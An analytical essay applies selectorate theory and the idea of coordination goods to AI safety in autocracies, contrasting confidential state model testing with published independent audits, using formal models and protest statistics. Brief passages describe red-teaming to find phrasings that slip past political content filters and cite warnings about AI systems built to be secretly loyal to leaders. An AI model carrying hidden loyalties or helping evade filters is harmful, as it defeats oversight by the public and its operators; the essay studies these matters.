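# Coordination Goods and Control-Oriented AI Safety in Autocracies

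## Two kinds of public goods and two kinds of AI safety work

A public good is a benefit that everyone in a society can enjoy, such as clean air or national defence. Some public goods, such as a free press, also help citizens organize against a ruler, while others, such as vaccination, hardly do. Political scientists call the first kind coordination goods, and their statistical work suggests that autocrats withhold them much more consistently than they withhold clinics or primary schools. AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence, may divide the same way. An autocrat could have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety work and suppress others.

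Suppose a state laboratory gives a language model several hundred requests for help in breaking into a power grid's computers, counts how often the model complies, and sends the count to a ministry. An independent group then runs the same test on the same model and publishes the results. Either test could prompt the developer to repair the model. But when the results are published, citizens also learn, all at the same time, that a company sold a dangerous product and that the ministry allowed it. The independent test also leaves behind a group of people who know how to uncover such problems and have an audience. A ruler who gladly funds the state laboratory's test might still want to stop the independent one.

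### Whom a ruler has to please

The reasoning starts from selectorate theory, an account of how leaders stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to keep power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give typical sizes in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. Under a directly elected president, nearly all adults belong to the selectorate, and about half of them form a winning coalition. A British-style prime minister needs only half the voters in half the districts, or a quarter of the selectorate. A junta depends on a small circle of officers.

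Leaders reward their coalitions with public goods and with private goods, which are rewards that a ruler can reserve for chosen supporters, such as a contract or a post. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) gives the total cost as pg + Wz, where g is the amount of public goods, p is their price, W is the number of people in the coalition, and z is the amount of private goods each of them receives. The size of the coalition therefore acts as the price of private goods. Giving every supporter a post worth $10,000 costs a ruler $1 million if the coalition has 100 people and $10 billion if it has a million. A clean river costs the same in both cases. As a coalition grows, its leader therefore has more reason to provide public goods instead of private ones.

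Most real policies mix the two. A defence budget protects the whole country, but in a small-coalition state much of it may go into overpriced contracts for cronies. A state contract to test AI models could likewise both protect the public and enrich cronies.

This explains how much a ruler spends on public goods in general, but not yet why the same ruler builds clinics but closes newspapers.

### Coordination goods and standard public goods

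In *Development and Democracy*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) asked why economic growth in China, Russia and elsewhere had not brought democracy. Growth ought to help an opposition, because it brings cities, better communications and more educated people, which make it easier to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a plan. They call these activities strategic coordination. An autocrat can't simply shut down all coordination, because firms and workers also need it and the regime depends partly on the taxes they pay.

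They answer that autocrats learned, by trial and error, to ration a particular subset of public goods. These coordination goods "critically affect the ability of political opponents to coordinate" but have "relatively little impact on economic growth". A ruler would want to withhold them because they help opponents, and can do so with little harm to growth.

They name four such goods:

- political rights, including free speech and the rights to organize and to demonstrate peacefully;
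- wider human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, protection against discrimination, and the right to travel;
- a diverse and largely unregulated press;
- accessible higher education, which teaches people to communicate and organize and enlarges the pool of possible opposition leaders.

They contrast these with public transport, health care, primary education and national defence. A government takes little political risk by supplying these goods, and it damages the economy and angers the public if it restricts any of them. Their example is Fidel Castro, who lost nothing politically by improving Cuban health care.

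Bueno de Mesquita and Downs concede that the two groups differ in degree, since most public goods give an opposition at least some help. In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a woman who would like to join an anti-government demonstration in the next town. She needs to hear about it and have a way to get there. Transport therefore helps protesters too, but a ruler who closed the roads would severely damage trade. Higher education is grouped with the coordination goods, but it fits awkwardly there because a modern economy needs graduates. AI presents a similar difficulty, because the training that equips someone to build a model also equips them to audit one.

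Governments can't easily justify withholding coordination goods on grounds of cost. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs point out that these goods are generally no more expensive than other public goods, and that jamming a radio station or breaking up an opposition movement can cost more than leaving it alone. The same should hold for AI audits. If a foundation or a university pays for an audit, the government mostly has to let it happen, so a tight state budget is unlikely to be the reason such audits are missing.

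In the later *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith qualify the claim about growth. They accept that suppressing these goods also makes it harder for people to coordinate economically, which lowers productivity. This loss matters less to a ruler with free resources, meaning revenue that does not depend on citizens' work, such as oil income or foreign aid. Because the loss matters more to some rulers than to others, they use a formal model to work out which rulers will accept it.

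In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the phrase "core public goods" for free assembly, free speech, a free press and transparent government, which the 2005 essay calls coordination goods. Readers could easily take "core" to mean basics like schools and clean water. The 2005 essay has a less confusing name for those basics, "standard public goods", and the contrast that matters for AI safety is between coordination goods and standard public goods.

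### AI safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines AI safety broadly, covering biased decisions and privacy violations as well as long-term threats to human agency. The severe end of this range is catastrophic AI risk, the risk of very large harm through misuse or loss of human control. Misuse is already a practical worry. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. Because an engineered disease would threaten autocrats as well as their subjects, protection against catastrophe looks much like national defence, one of the goods that autocrats have little reason to fear.

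Writers have treated AI safety as a public good for at least a decade. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the economist Scott Barrett's taxonomy of global public goods to "friendly AI", an older term for AI whose aims are good for people. Blomquist and colleagues explain that markets and governments may supply too little safety because each company or country bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each is tempted to wait for the others. In this literature, "coordination" means cooperation among states and companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a typical problem, in which American officials reportedly asked two companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. For coordination goods, the relevant question is instead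 whether British or American citizens would learn the results.

Other writers have come close from the political side. A forum post, *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, argues that AI will reduce the number of people a leader needs in a winning coalition. An opinion article in the Miami Herald, *From oversight to coercion*, accuses authoritarian governments of distorting AI safety to make technology companies obey. The closest is *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), in The Strategist, the online magazine of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It criticizes the usual meaning of AI safety for omitting abuse by governments, claims that the Chinese government has adopted a definition that puts regime security above human wellbeing, and asks democracies to protect the researchers, journalists and auditors who test AI systems.

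No published work appears to have sorted AI safety activities into coordination goods and standard public goods. The classifications that follow are inferences from a theory developed with newspapers, universities and public meetings in mind.

### Two tests for sorting the work

To coordinate strategically, opponents have to spread information, which suggests looking at who receives the findings of a piece of safety work. They also have to recruit, choose leaders and plan, which suggests looking at whether the work sustains organizations that the state does not direct.

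A finding that goes only to a ministry informs the ruler, while a published finding can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. People join a protest more readily when discontent is common knowledge. *Transparency, Protest and Autocratic Instability* reports that transparency destabilizes autocracies through mass protest, which is some general evidence that rulers should worry about this effect.

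The recipient of an evaluation's results can change while the method stays the same. In June 2026, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed reports that the US government had told the Commerce Department affiliate that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing its reports on their capabilities. An executive order that month asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News, the framework for these reviews remains confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*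 that a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce key ones.

These events took place in a country with competitive elections. Secrecy of this sort also has an ordinary security motive, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers. So a government's silence about its own tests is weak evidence that it fears scrutiny, while a ban on other people's tests would be much stronger evidence.

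That is why the organizational test is also needed. A state laboratory can publish a scorecard that informs citizens, but this does not create a group of people who can keep investigating when the laboratory stops publishing. An independent auditor under a confidentiality contract tells the public nothing for now, but it remains an outside organization with its own skills, staff and income. Fully independent scrutiny requires people who choose their own questions and are free to publish the answers. Control-oriented AI safety is work whose findings and powers go to the state.

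The table applies both tests to eight activities, as people commonly practise them.

| Activity | Who receives the findings | Does it sustain organizations that the state does not direct? | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters, which block certain answers | The developer, and the state where it demands them | No | Standard public good for weapons recipes; content control for politics |
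| Model registration, in which developers file details of a model with an authority | The state | No | Control-oriented |
| Cyber testing, which measures a model's skill at breaking into computers | The state or the developer; the public if the tester publishes | Only if outsiders do the testing | Either |
| Alignment research, on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | Developers and other researchers | Somewhat, through university groups and institutes | Mostly standard |
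| Incident reports, on harm or near misses | A regulator, or the public | Indirectly, by giving journalists and researchers material | Either |
| Outside audits of a developer or its models | The developer; the public if the auditor may publish | Yes | Coordination good if published |
| Whistleblower protection | Whoever the law allows an employee to tell | Yes, if that includes the press or outside groups | Either |
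| Studies of state surveillance | The public | Yes | Coordination good |

Two of the rows need more explanation than fits in a cell. Content filters are the hardest to classify. The same software can refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, which protects everyone, and refuse to discuss a banned protest, which takes away some of the free speech and press freedom on the 2005 list. The second use is not a public good of any kind, but a government can present both as safety and require both in a single rule. Counting them together therefore overstates how much an autocrat does for AI safety.

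Most forms of alignment research look politically harmless. A better method for making a model follow instructions involves no accusation against anyone and is worth money to the companies that use it, so it resembles engineering education more than journalism. At least one form, research on how to detect hidden loyalties in AI systems, is an exception. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, and that military and government leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems that answer only to them. A ruler would presumably welcome this research for checking a general's drones, but be much less willing to let outsiders use it to check the palace guard's.

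Whistleblowing shows how quickly a technical worry can lead people to organize. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies posted a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to change policy and were not trying to topple a government, but collecting more than 1,000 names around a shared demand is still strategic coordination. A hotline that carried each complaint separately to a ministry would have given officials much of the same information without producing a list of people who shared the demand.

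### One technique on both sides

Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, applies to every category in the table. The tester writes inputs meant to make a model misbehave, records which ones succeed, and looks for patterns. Suppose the tester finds phrasings that get a model to discuss a forbidden political subject. A censor's office can use them to close gaps in the filter, and a researcher outside the state can use the same list to show which subjects the filter hides and how thoroughly. The prompts and scoring may be identical. The Strategist asks democracies to require the disclosure of hidden moderation filters, and outsiders would use red-teaming to check whether the disclosure was honest.

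An observer therefore learns little from the fact that an autocracy "does red-teaming" or has a safety institute. The useful facts are who picked the questions, who saw the answers, and what happened to anyone who ran the test without permission.

### Whether suppression is cheap

Independent scrutiny of AI fits the political half of the 2005 definition fairly well, but its fit with the economic half is more doubtful. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs could point to countries whose economies had grown for years while they censored the press. Published AI audits are too new to provide similar evidence.

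An autocrat might reason that losing outside auditors would do little harm, since company engineers and state laboratories can look for the same faults and auditors are a tiny part of any economy. But outsiders sometimes find faults that insiders missed or had an interest in missing, and foreign customers may want evidence from someone other than the seller's government. A crackdown on auditors could also drive away people who would have built models. If Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are right about free resources, these losses should matter less to a ruler funded by oil than to one who relies on taxing a technology industry.

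The definition of coordination goods considers only how much suppressing them reduces economic growth, so it leaves out catastrophic AI risk. A ruler who silences a newspaper loses some useful information about corrupt officials, but silencing the only people likely to notice that a model can help design a pathogen may do far more harm, to the ruler and everyone else. How much this should worry a ruler depends on whether confidential state testing catches the same dangers as open scrutiny. If it does, the ruler can suppress critics and still be protected. If it misses many of them, suppressing independent scrutiny harms even a regime that cares only about its own survival.

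## Theory: when a ruler supplies, withholds or permits scrutiny

Political scientists and economists have built several formal models of rulers who decide how much freedom to allow newspapers, public meetings and critics. In some models, the ruler suppresses scrutiny because it helps people revolt, while in others the ruler tolerates some scrutiny because it exposes corrupt or incompetent subordinates. None of these models deals with AI, so the applications to AI safety are again inferences.

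### A leader with two kinds of rival

In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built the model closest to the idea of coordination goods. The leader faces a challenger, who wants to take over under the existing rules and needs to lure away part of the winning coalition. The leader also faces a revolutionary, who wants to replace the rules and promises a new coalition of half the population.

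In each round of the game, the leader, the challenger and the revolutionary each propose a mix of public and private goods. Members of the selectorate choose between the leader and the challenger. If the leader survives, the residents whom the revolutionary has courted decide whether to rebel. Whoever holds power at the end carries out the promised policy, and the next round begins.

Public goods please people and make them more productive, which brings in taxes, but they also help opponents organize. The leader has to weigh all of this within a budget:

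R + Nrf(g) ≥ pg + Wz

The left side is income. R stands for free resources such as oil money, N is the number of taxpaying residents, and r is the tax rate. Each resident produces f(g), which rises with public goods g, but by less with each added unit. The right side is the same spending as before, g units of public goods at price p and z units of private goods for each of W supporters. The leader keeps whatever is left. The chance that a revolt succeeds also rises with g, and is written here as ρ(g) to distinguish it from the tax rate r.

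To survive the challenger, the leader must satisfy a loyalty condition:

v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)](1 − W/S)u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

v and u are the values people put on public and private goods, S is the size of the selectorate, and δ is how much people care about the next round relative to this one. The right side is the best offer the challenger can make by spending the whole budget. The leader can match it with less money because of the middle term. Once in office, a new leader reshuffles the coalition and keeps the people he likes best, so anyone who defects gives up a lasting place for only a W/S chance of one. In a state where 100 of 10,000 people share the spoils, a defector has a 99% chance of losing them later.

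To survive the revolutionary, the leader must satisfy a revolt condition:

ρ(g) × [V − v(g)/(1 − δ)] ≤ k

V is what a participant would get from a successful revolution, v(g)/(1 − δ) is what they would get by staying at home and enjoying the leader's public goods indefinitely, and k is the cost of taking part. People stay at home if the expected gain from taking part is no greater than the cost. More public goods raise the chance that a revolution succeeds, but they also reduce what people gain from success, because they are already better off under the leader.

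### Why the middle is dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this with a country of 10,000 residents, all of them in the selectorate. The tax rate is one half, free resources are 1,000, a unit of public goods costs 200, and joining a revolt lowers a resident's payoff by 7. A revolt has a 50% chance of success when the government supplies 270 units of public goods, and the chance rises steeply around that point. These assumptions give a V of about 50.4. The table shows the revolt condition, recomputed from their parameters.

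| Public goods supplied | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Gain if it succeeds | Expected gain | Do people rebel at a cost of 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12% | 25.9 | 3.1 | No |
| 233 | 35% | 19.9 | 7.0 | Break-even |
| 350 | 79% | 13.0 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 465 | 96% | 7.3 | 7.0 | Break-even |
| 550 | 99% | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |

Between 233 and 465 units, people are able to organize and have a reason to. At 150 they are miserable but can't organize, and at 550 they could organize easily but have little reason to.

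A leader who faced only the challenger would supply more public goods as the coalition grew, reaching 233 units with a coalition of 39 people and 465 with a coalition of 662. Revolt therefore threatens every leader with a coalition between those sizes. Such a leader can cut public goods to 233, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call contraction, or raise them to 465, which they call expansion. In their example, the leader prefers contraction up to a coalition of 494 and expansion above that.

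Whether a leader gains more by contracting or expanding public goods depends on how many supporters must be paid. After paying for public goods, a leader who contracts them has about 30,700 left, against 15,800 for one who expands them. But supporters who lose public goods want private goods to make up for them. With a coalition of 100, the leader keeps roughly 21,400 after compensating supporters for contraction, compared with 11,600 under expansion. With 494 supporters, private rewards take about 19,600 under contraction but only 4,700 under expansion, so the leader keeps a little over 11,000 either way.

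Bueno de Mesquita and Smith study only the outcomes in which the leader always survives, so no revolt takes place in their equilibrium, but the threat of one still changes policy. A government that has never faced a protest about AI might likewise restrict AI auditors for fear of one, so an observer could infer very little about its motives from the absence of protest.

Each response also affects what the leader can do later. In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that expansion also helps the next organizers, so the leader will probably have to concede more. Contraction makes supporters more dependent on private rewards and less inclined to resist when the leader shrinks the coalition. If the same holds for AI, a ruler deciding whether to license an independent audit institute should worry more about its influence in ten years than about an embarrassing first report.

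### What free resources change

Free resources such as oil money make it easier for a ruler to bear the economic loss from suppressing coordination goods, because the money arrives whether or not citizens can read a free newspaper. They also give ordinary citizens more to gain from revolt. In a small-coalition country the leader and a few supporters take most of the oil money, while under a democracy much of it would go into public goods. The ruler therefore has to provide more public goods to keep citizens from revolting. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that as free resources grow, revolt begins to threaten leaders with smaller coalitions, and a leader who cuts public goods instead has to cut them further.

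They also expect free resources to widen the range of coalition sizes over which contraction is the better response, but this rests on simulations, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the exact parameters. Solving their own example again with free resources of 10,000 instead of 1,000 doesn't show this widening. The coalition size at which revolt first threatens falls from 39 to about 18, and the size at which the leader switches to expansion falls from 494 to roughly 465. The theory therefore links free resources to contraction most firmly in narrow regimes, such as juntas and royal families, and less definitely in broader autocracies.

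### One public good where the argument needs two

This game's most serious limit for AI safety is that it contains a single public good. The quantity g covers clinics, roads and newspapers, so a leader who cuts g closes clinics along with newspapers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge this, and in their statistical tests they measure only goods that help people organize, since they reason that something like public health does little for a mass movement. The claim that rulers single out coordination goods comes from Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's verbal argument in 2005 and is not derived from the game's equations.

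A derivation could split g into two goods, each with its own effect on output and on the chance of a successful revolt. A threatened ruler would first cut the good whose removal most reduces the chance of revolt per unit of income lost. If newspapers help rebels more than clinics do and add less to output, the ruler would cut newspapers first. But coordination goods are defined by these two properties, so the conclusion would follow almost directly from the assumption. The hard part would be measuring the two effects.

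The example uses a single good, so it also leaves out a difference in cost. Each unit costs 200, so supplying fewer saves money. With a coalition of 100 and no threat of revolt, the leader would supply about 286 units. Cutting supply to 233 loses about 8,000 in taxes but saves more than 10,000 in spending. A ban on privately funded AI audits saves almost nothing, so a ruler who depends on taxes would have little to offset any economic loss. Suppressing scrutiny should be less attractive to such a ruler than the example suggests.

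### Why publication matters more than information

In the game, ρ(g) rises with g, and common knowledge helps to explain why. Gilli and Li (2019), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, summarize a mechanism from the work of Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland in which public information changes what people believe about other people's beliefs, so they can form a shared expectation that a protest would succeed.

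Suppose an automated system wrongly stops the welfare payments of 1,000 people in a city, each of whom would march to the town hall if at least 200 others came. The ministry discovers the fault and writes privately to each of them. All 1,000 now know that the system failed, but as far as each knows, his could be an isolated case, so nobody marches. If a newspaper prints the figure of 1,000, each victim may learn nothing new about his own case, but he learns that there are enough people for a march and that the others have learned it too.

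This suggests that some published AI findings should worry a ruler much more than others. If a report shows that a surveillance system misidentifies members of one ethnic group, many people learn that they share a grievance and whom to blame. A paper showing that a model gives unusually good advice on growing viruses identifies no such group of victims, although readers may ask why the ministry approved the model. A ruler thinking only about revolt should therefore worry less about published research on biological misuse than about research on policing.

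### Two safety programmes

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how these considerations might combine. Suppose that holding office is worth 100 to the ruler, so avoiding one percentage point of risk of losing it is worth 1. The ruler can pay for confidential testing by a state laboratory or support published scrutiny by outsiders.

| | Confidential testing | Published scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
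| Risk of an AI accident that ends the regime | Falls by 1 point: +1 | Falls by 2 points: +2 |
| Risk of a successful revolt | Falls by 0.5 points: +0.5 | Rises by 3 points: −3 |
| Cost | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Net value to the ruler | +1 | −1.5 |

Testing slightly lowers the risk of revolt because officials learn early how opponents might use a model and can block those uses. The ruler rejects scrutiny even though it reduces accident risk by twice as much as testing does.

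Scrutiny costs 0.5 and raises revolt risk by 3 points, so it beats doing nothing only if it cuts accident risk by more than 3.5 points. Confidential testing is worth 1, so scrutiny beats testing only if it cuts accident risk by more than 4.5 points. If the ruler also tests, adding scrutiny is worthwhile only if it removes more than 3.5 points of accident risk that testing missed.

The answer is just as sensitive to the revolt figure. With the accident figure left at 2 points, scrutiny would beat doing nothing if it raised revolt risk by less than 1.5 points, and would beat testing if it raised it by less than 0.5. Scrutiny might raise revolt risk that little in a country where few people would protest over AI.

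The example counts only accidents that would remove the ruler. A failure that killed thousands of people but left the government in place would count as zero in the table, as would harm to foreigners. Citizens making the same calculation for themselves would count all of these harms, which is one reason even a perfectly rational autocrat might choose too little safety. The example also assumes that the state laboratory tells the ruler the truth.

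### Rulers who need honest bad news

That assumption is doubtful. Gilli and Li describe the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that the people around a dictator exaggerate good news and hide bad news. The dictator expects this, so he doesn't trust what he hears and lacks the information to run the economy well.

In *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin model how a ruler without competitive elections can find out whether officials are doing their jobs. A secret service can report on officials, but it can also collude with them, and preventing collusion is costly. Free media gather information from many places and are harder for officials to capture, but they might help citizens coordinate against the ruler. A ruler with abundant natural resources has less interest in making officials perform well, so free media are less likely in resource-rich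 countries. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found this pattern in data across countries and over time.

A state testing laboratory would be the AI equivalent of the secret service. Suppose a provincial government has invested in a local AI company and its officials can influence the laboratory's staff. The ruler could then receive a clean report on a dangerous model. In the two-programme example, if collusion hid four-fifths of what testing should have found, testing would cut accident risk by only 0.2 points and its net value would fall from +1 to +0.2. Published scrutiny, at −1.5, would still be worse. Dishonest testers give the ruler a reason to listen to outsiders, but the ruler still needs a way to do so without encouraging revolt.

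### Permission up to a limit

In *China's Strategic Censorship*, Lorentzen (2014) argues that a regime can get much of the benefit of a free press without risking overthrow. The regime lets journalists investigate low-level officials and adjusts how much they may report according to the level of social tension. *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009), a preliminary draft on the same theme, works through the mechanism in detail.

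In the draft's model, a central government supervises many local officials, each responsible for one community. A community can do badly because its official is corrupt or because the whole country is doing badly. Each community knows how it is doing but not how many others are discontented. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly, up to a limit set by the government. The government punishes the official in charge of any community that appears in the news, including some who were honest but unlucky. More reporting reduces the burden of punishment on the government, because a milder penalty is enough to deter a corrupt official who is likely to be caught, and very harsh penalties are disproportionately burdensome to impose.

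An invented example shows why a limit on reports of discontent can prevent revolt. Suppose the share of discontented communities is equally likely to be 10%, 30% or 55%. The chance that a revolt succeeds equals the share of communities that join, and a discontented community joins only if it puts that chance above 50%. If journalists report everything, communities revolt in the 55% year. If the government caps reports at 20%, the 30% and 55% years look the same. A discontented community should then think the 55% year more likely, because discontent is more common in that year, but it still puts the chance of success at only about 46% and doesn't join. A cap of 40% would be too high, because only the 55% year would produce that many reports and communities would know that they should revolt.

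The draft compares this loose censorship with full media freedom, tight censorship and a complete blackout. Loose censorship becomes more attractive than full freedom as the profits of office grow, because the ruler has more to lose in a revolt. It becomes more attractive than tight censorship when corruption does serious economic damage. Lorentzen also expects rulers to use the press more where party discipline and police investigations work badly.

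For AI, this suggests that a ruler might let reporters and researchers expose a hospital's faulty diagnostic software, a company's leaking chatbot or a city's broken welfare system. The ruler would keep them away from the central security services and stop them when there were too many reports. In the two-programme example, if this limited scrutiny cut accident risk by 1.75 points, left revolt risk unchanged and cost 0.5, it would be worth +1.25, slightly more than honest confidential testing and much more than testing corrupted by collusion.

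The halt also makes Lorentzen's model hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk. Under censorship, the government is as ignorant as everyone else of the cases that journalists never reported. In the invented example, journalists report every bad case in the 10% year, two-thirds of them in the 30% year, and only about 36% in the 55% year, so the ruler learns of the smallest share in the worst year. A ruler can tolerate missing a case of local bribery, but missing a report about a model that helps people make biological weapons could be disastrous. A ruler who understood this might exempt the gravest dangers from the limit or have them reported through a separate confidential channel.

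Lorentzen's draft also argues that a government's promise to leave the press alone is believable only if the government uses press reports to discipline officials. Such a government has something to lose by breaking the promise, whereas one that doesn't use the reports could cut them back whenever they turned unfavourable. So an official policy of welcoming outside AI audits would be more believable if the authorities regularly punished companies or officials based on the findings.

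Permitting limited scrutiny works only if censors can keep critics to local matters and control the total volume of criticism. In an extension of the published model, more uncontrollable information, for example from the internet, may lead a regime to reduce media freedom. AI models that anyone can download and test at home could have a similar effect. If citizens will learn about some failures whatever the censors do, the ruler can permit fewer reports before discontent becomes obvious.

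An observer could distinguish Lorentzen's account, limited permission, from simple contraction by looking at reports on local AI failures. Under simple contraction, a frightened ruler reduces published criticism on every subject. Under limited permission, critics of a local company work openly for a time and then have to stop, perhaps without having changed their methods. The subject of the criticism also matters, and *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes censors distinguishing between subjects in this way.

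### When insiders know too much

Gilli and Li ask what happens when the people around a dictator become better informed about him. In their model, some dictators want what the public wants, while bad ones can gain privately from harmful policies. Members of the selectorate can mount a coup, and if they leave a bad dictator in power, citizens may revolt.

If insiders are unsure whether a dictator is good or bad, a bad one has a reason to choose good policies, because these protect his reputation and his job. But if insiders know he is bad and are strong, meaning that each has a good chance of keeping their own privileges under a new leader, they will remove him whatever he does. He then takes what he can, since good behaviour no longer helps him stay.

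Suppose, for illustration, that half of all dictators are bad and that concern for reputation would make a bad one behave well 60% of the time. Harmful policies would then occur 20% of the time. If strong insiders know the dictator's type, every bad dictator chooses the harmful policy, and the figure rises to 50%. The result depends on how much power citizens and insiders hold. When insiders are well informed, harmful policies are rarer if citizens are strong enough to punish them but not so strong that they revolt regardless. If citizens and insiders are both weak, a bad dictator behaves badly with or without the extra information.

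In the model, the harmful information is about the ruler's character and reaches the inner circle. The model has little bearing on whether a ruler should know about dangerous software or whether the public should see an audit, so it is not a general case against AI transparency.

Safety work can cause trouble for an autocrat even when it is confidential. Suppose a state laboratory tests the army's AI systems and finds that the leader has had them secretly built to obey him alone. Even if the finding never leaves the capital, generals who hear of it learn what he intends for them. An autocrat might therefore want the results of some confidential tests reported to him personally, and might forbid other tests altogether. He also has little reason to try to win back insiders' trust by being careful with dangerous AI if they have already decided to remove him.

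### Could AI income work like oil?

AI could also change how much a ruler needs citizens. For now, though, most income from AI is more like tax revenue from an industry than oil revenue, because AI companies need engineers who can emigrate, customers who can choose another product, and a wider economy that finds uses for what they sell.

If a state owned large data centres whose systems did much of the work now done by taxpayers, R would grow in the budget constraint and the tax term Nrf(g) would shrink. Output would also respond less to public goods, since machines can work without a free press or higher education. A ruler could then suppress coordination goods at a lower economic cost than any tax-dependent government faces now. This effect would be in addition to the smaller winning coalitions that the forum post on selectorate theory predicts.

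Bigger revenue would also make office more valuable. If the value of office in the two-programme example doubled to 200 and nothing else changed, confidential testing would be worth +2.5 and published scrutiny −2.5, so the gap between them would double. The ruler would prefer testing more strongly, but he would still switch to scrutiny if it cut accident risk by more than 4.5 points.

AI might also replace some of the watchdogs. In Lorentzen's model, the ruler tolerates journalists because the state can't easily monitor its own officials. Software that reads every official's accounts and messages would reduce the ruler's need for journalists, provided the officials couldn't tamper with it.

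Unlike an oil-rich ruler, who can let the bureaucracy decay and still sell oil, a ruler who lives on income from AI systems loses money when they fail, and could lose control of the state if they fail badly enough. He would therefore care a great deal about honest reports on their safety, although Egorov, Guriev and Sonin expect a resource-rich ruler to care less about honest reports from subordinates. He would have less need of a productive, well-informed public and more need of testers whom the systems' builders can't bribe or intimidate. Rival state laboratories that check each other's results, or foreign auditors bound by secrecy, might look to him like a way to get honest reports without his own public seeing them.

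## Cross-national statistics on freedoms, protest and rulers' survival

If coordination goods are as dangerous to autocrats as the theory claims, autocrats who allow a free press should face more protest and lose office sooner, while those who build clinics should not. Political scientists have tested these predictions with data on more than 100 countries, mostly from the 1970s to the early 2000s. They have fairly good evidence that autocracies with a freer press have more protest, and that oil-rich autocrats allow less press freedom. There is less evidence that clinics differ from a free press in their effects, because few studies measured both.

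### How much a free press endangers an autocrat

In a study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that press freedom and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent. Other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it. They based their 2005 essay, which also appeared as the Hoover Institution's *Richer but Not Freer*, on this study.

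They do not say whether the 15 to 20 percent is a relative change or a change in percentage points. The table shows what each reading would mean for a government that otherwise has a 90% chance of surviving the year. It also includes a third, looser reading, in which the percentage refers to the risk of losing power.

| Reading | Chance of surviving the year | Risk of losing power |
|---|---|---|
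| No press freedom or civil liberties | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of survival falls by 15–20% of its value | 72–76.5% | 23.5–28% |
| Chance of survival falls by 15–20 percentage points | 70–75% | 25–30% |
| Risk of losing power rises by 15–20% of its value | 88–88.5% | 11.5–12% |

On either of the first two readings, these freedoms more than double the risk of losing power. The third reading would make the effect far smaller. It doesn't match the essay's wording, but researchers who study survival often express their results as changes in risk. The essay has no results table or description of the method that would settle the question. In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite a 2006 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, *Strategic Coordination, Public Goods, and Political Survival*, whose title suggests that it is the technical version of the essay.

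The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A ruler who is already negotiating with the opposition might lift censorship a few months before leaving office, and press freedom could then appear in the statistics to have caused a fall that would have happened anyway.

In the same study, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that countries could sustain significant growth while suppressing coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income per person. An autocracy that hopes to grow rich from advanced technology might therefore lose more growth to suppression later than it does now.

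### Press freedom, earthquakes and protest

In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith test one step of the mechanism, the effect of press freedom on protest. They measure protest by counting anti-government demonstrations, riots, general strikes and revolutions in each country and year. They measure press freedom using ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that classes each country's press as not free, partly free or free. They compare each country with itself over time and account for the previous year's protest and economic conditions.

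In countries with the smallest winning coalitions, a serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and one step up the press-freedom scale raised it slightly more. Neither had a significant effect in countries with large coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose earthquakes because no leader can foresee them. An earthquake also shows how well a government copes, and it can bring displaced people together in camps, where organizers can reach them.

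Only the earthquake is a natural experiment, however. Rulers choose how free the press is, and protesters sometimes force them to loosen control. The counts of protest also come from news reports, so they can rise when censorship ends even if protest doesn't. If a country has 20 demonstrations every year, and newspapers report 5 under censorship and 15 after it ends, the data would show protest tripling. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worry that coverage differs between countries. Comparing each country with itself over time removes permanent differences in coverage, but not changes in coverage that come with a freer press.

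*Transparency, Protest and Autocratic Instability* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2015) links mass protest to economic transparency, meaning governments' disclosure of economic data. An autocrat might therefore have reason to worry about a state AI laboratory that published its findings, even if no independent auditor existed.

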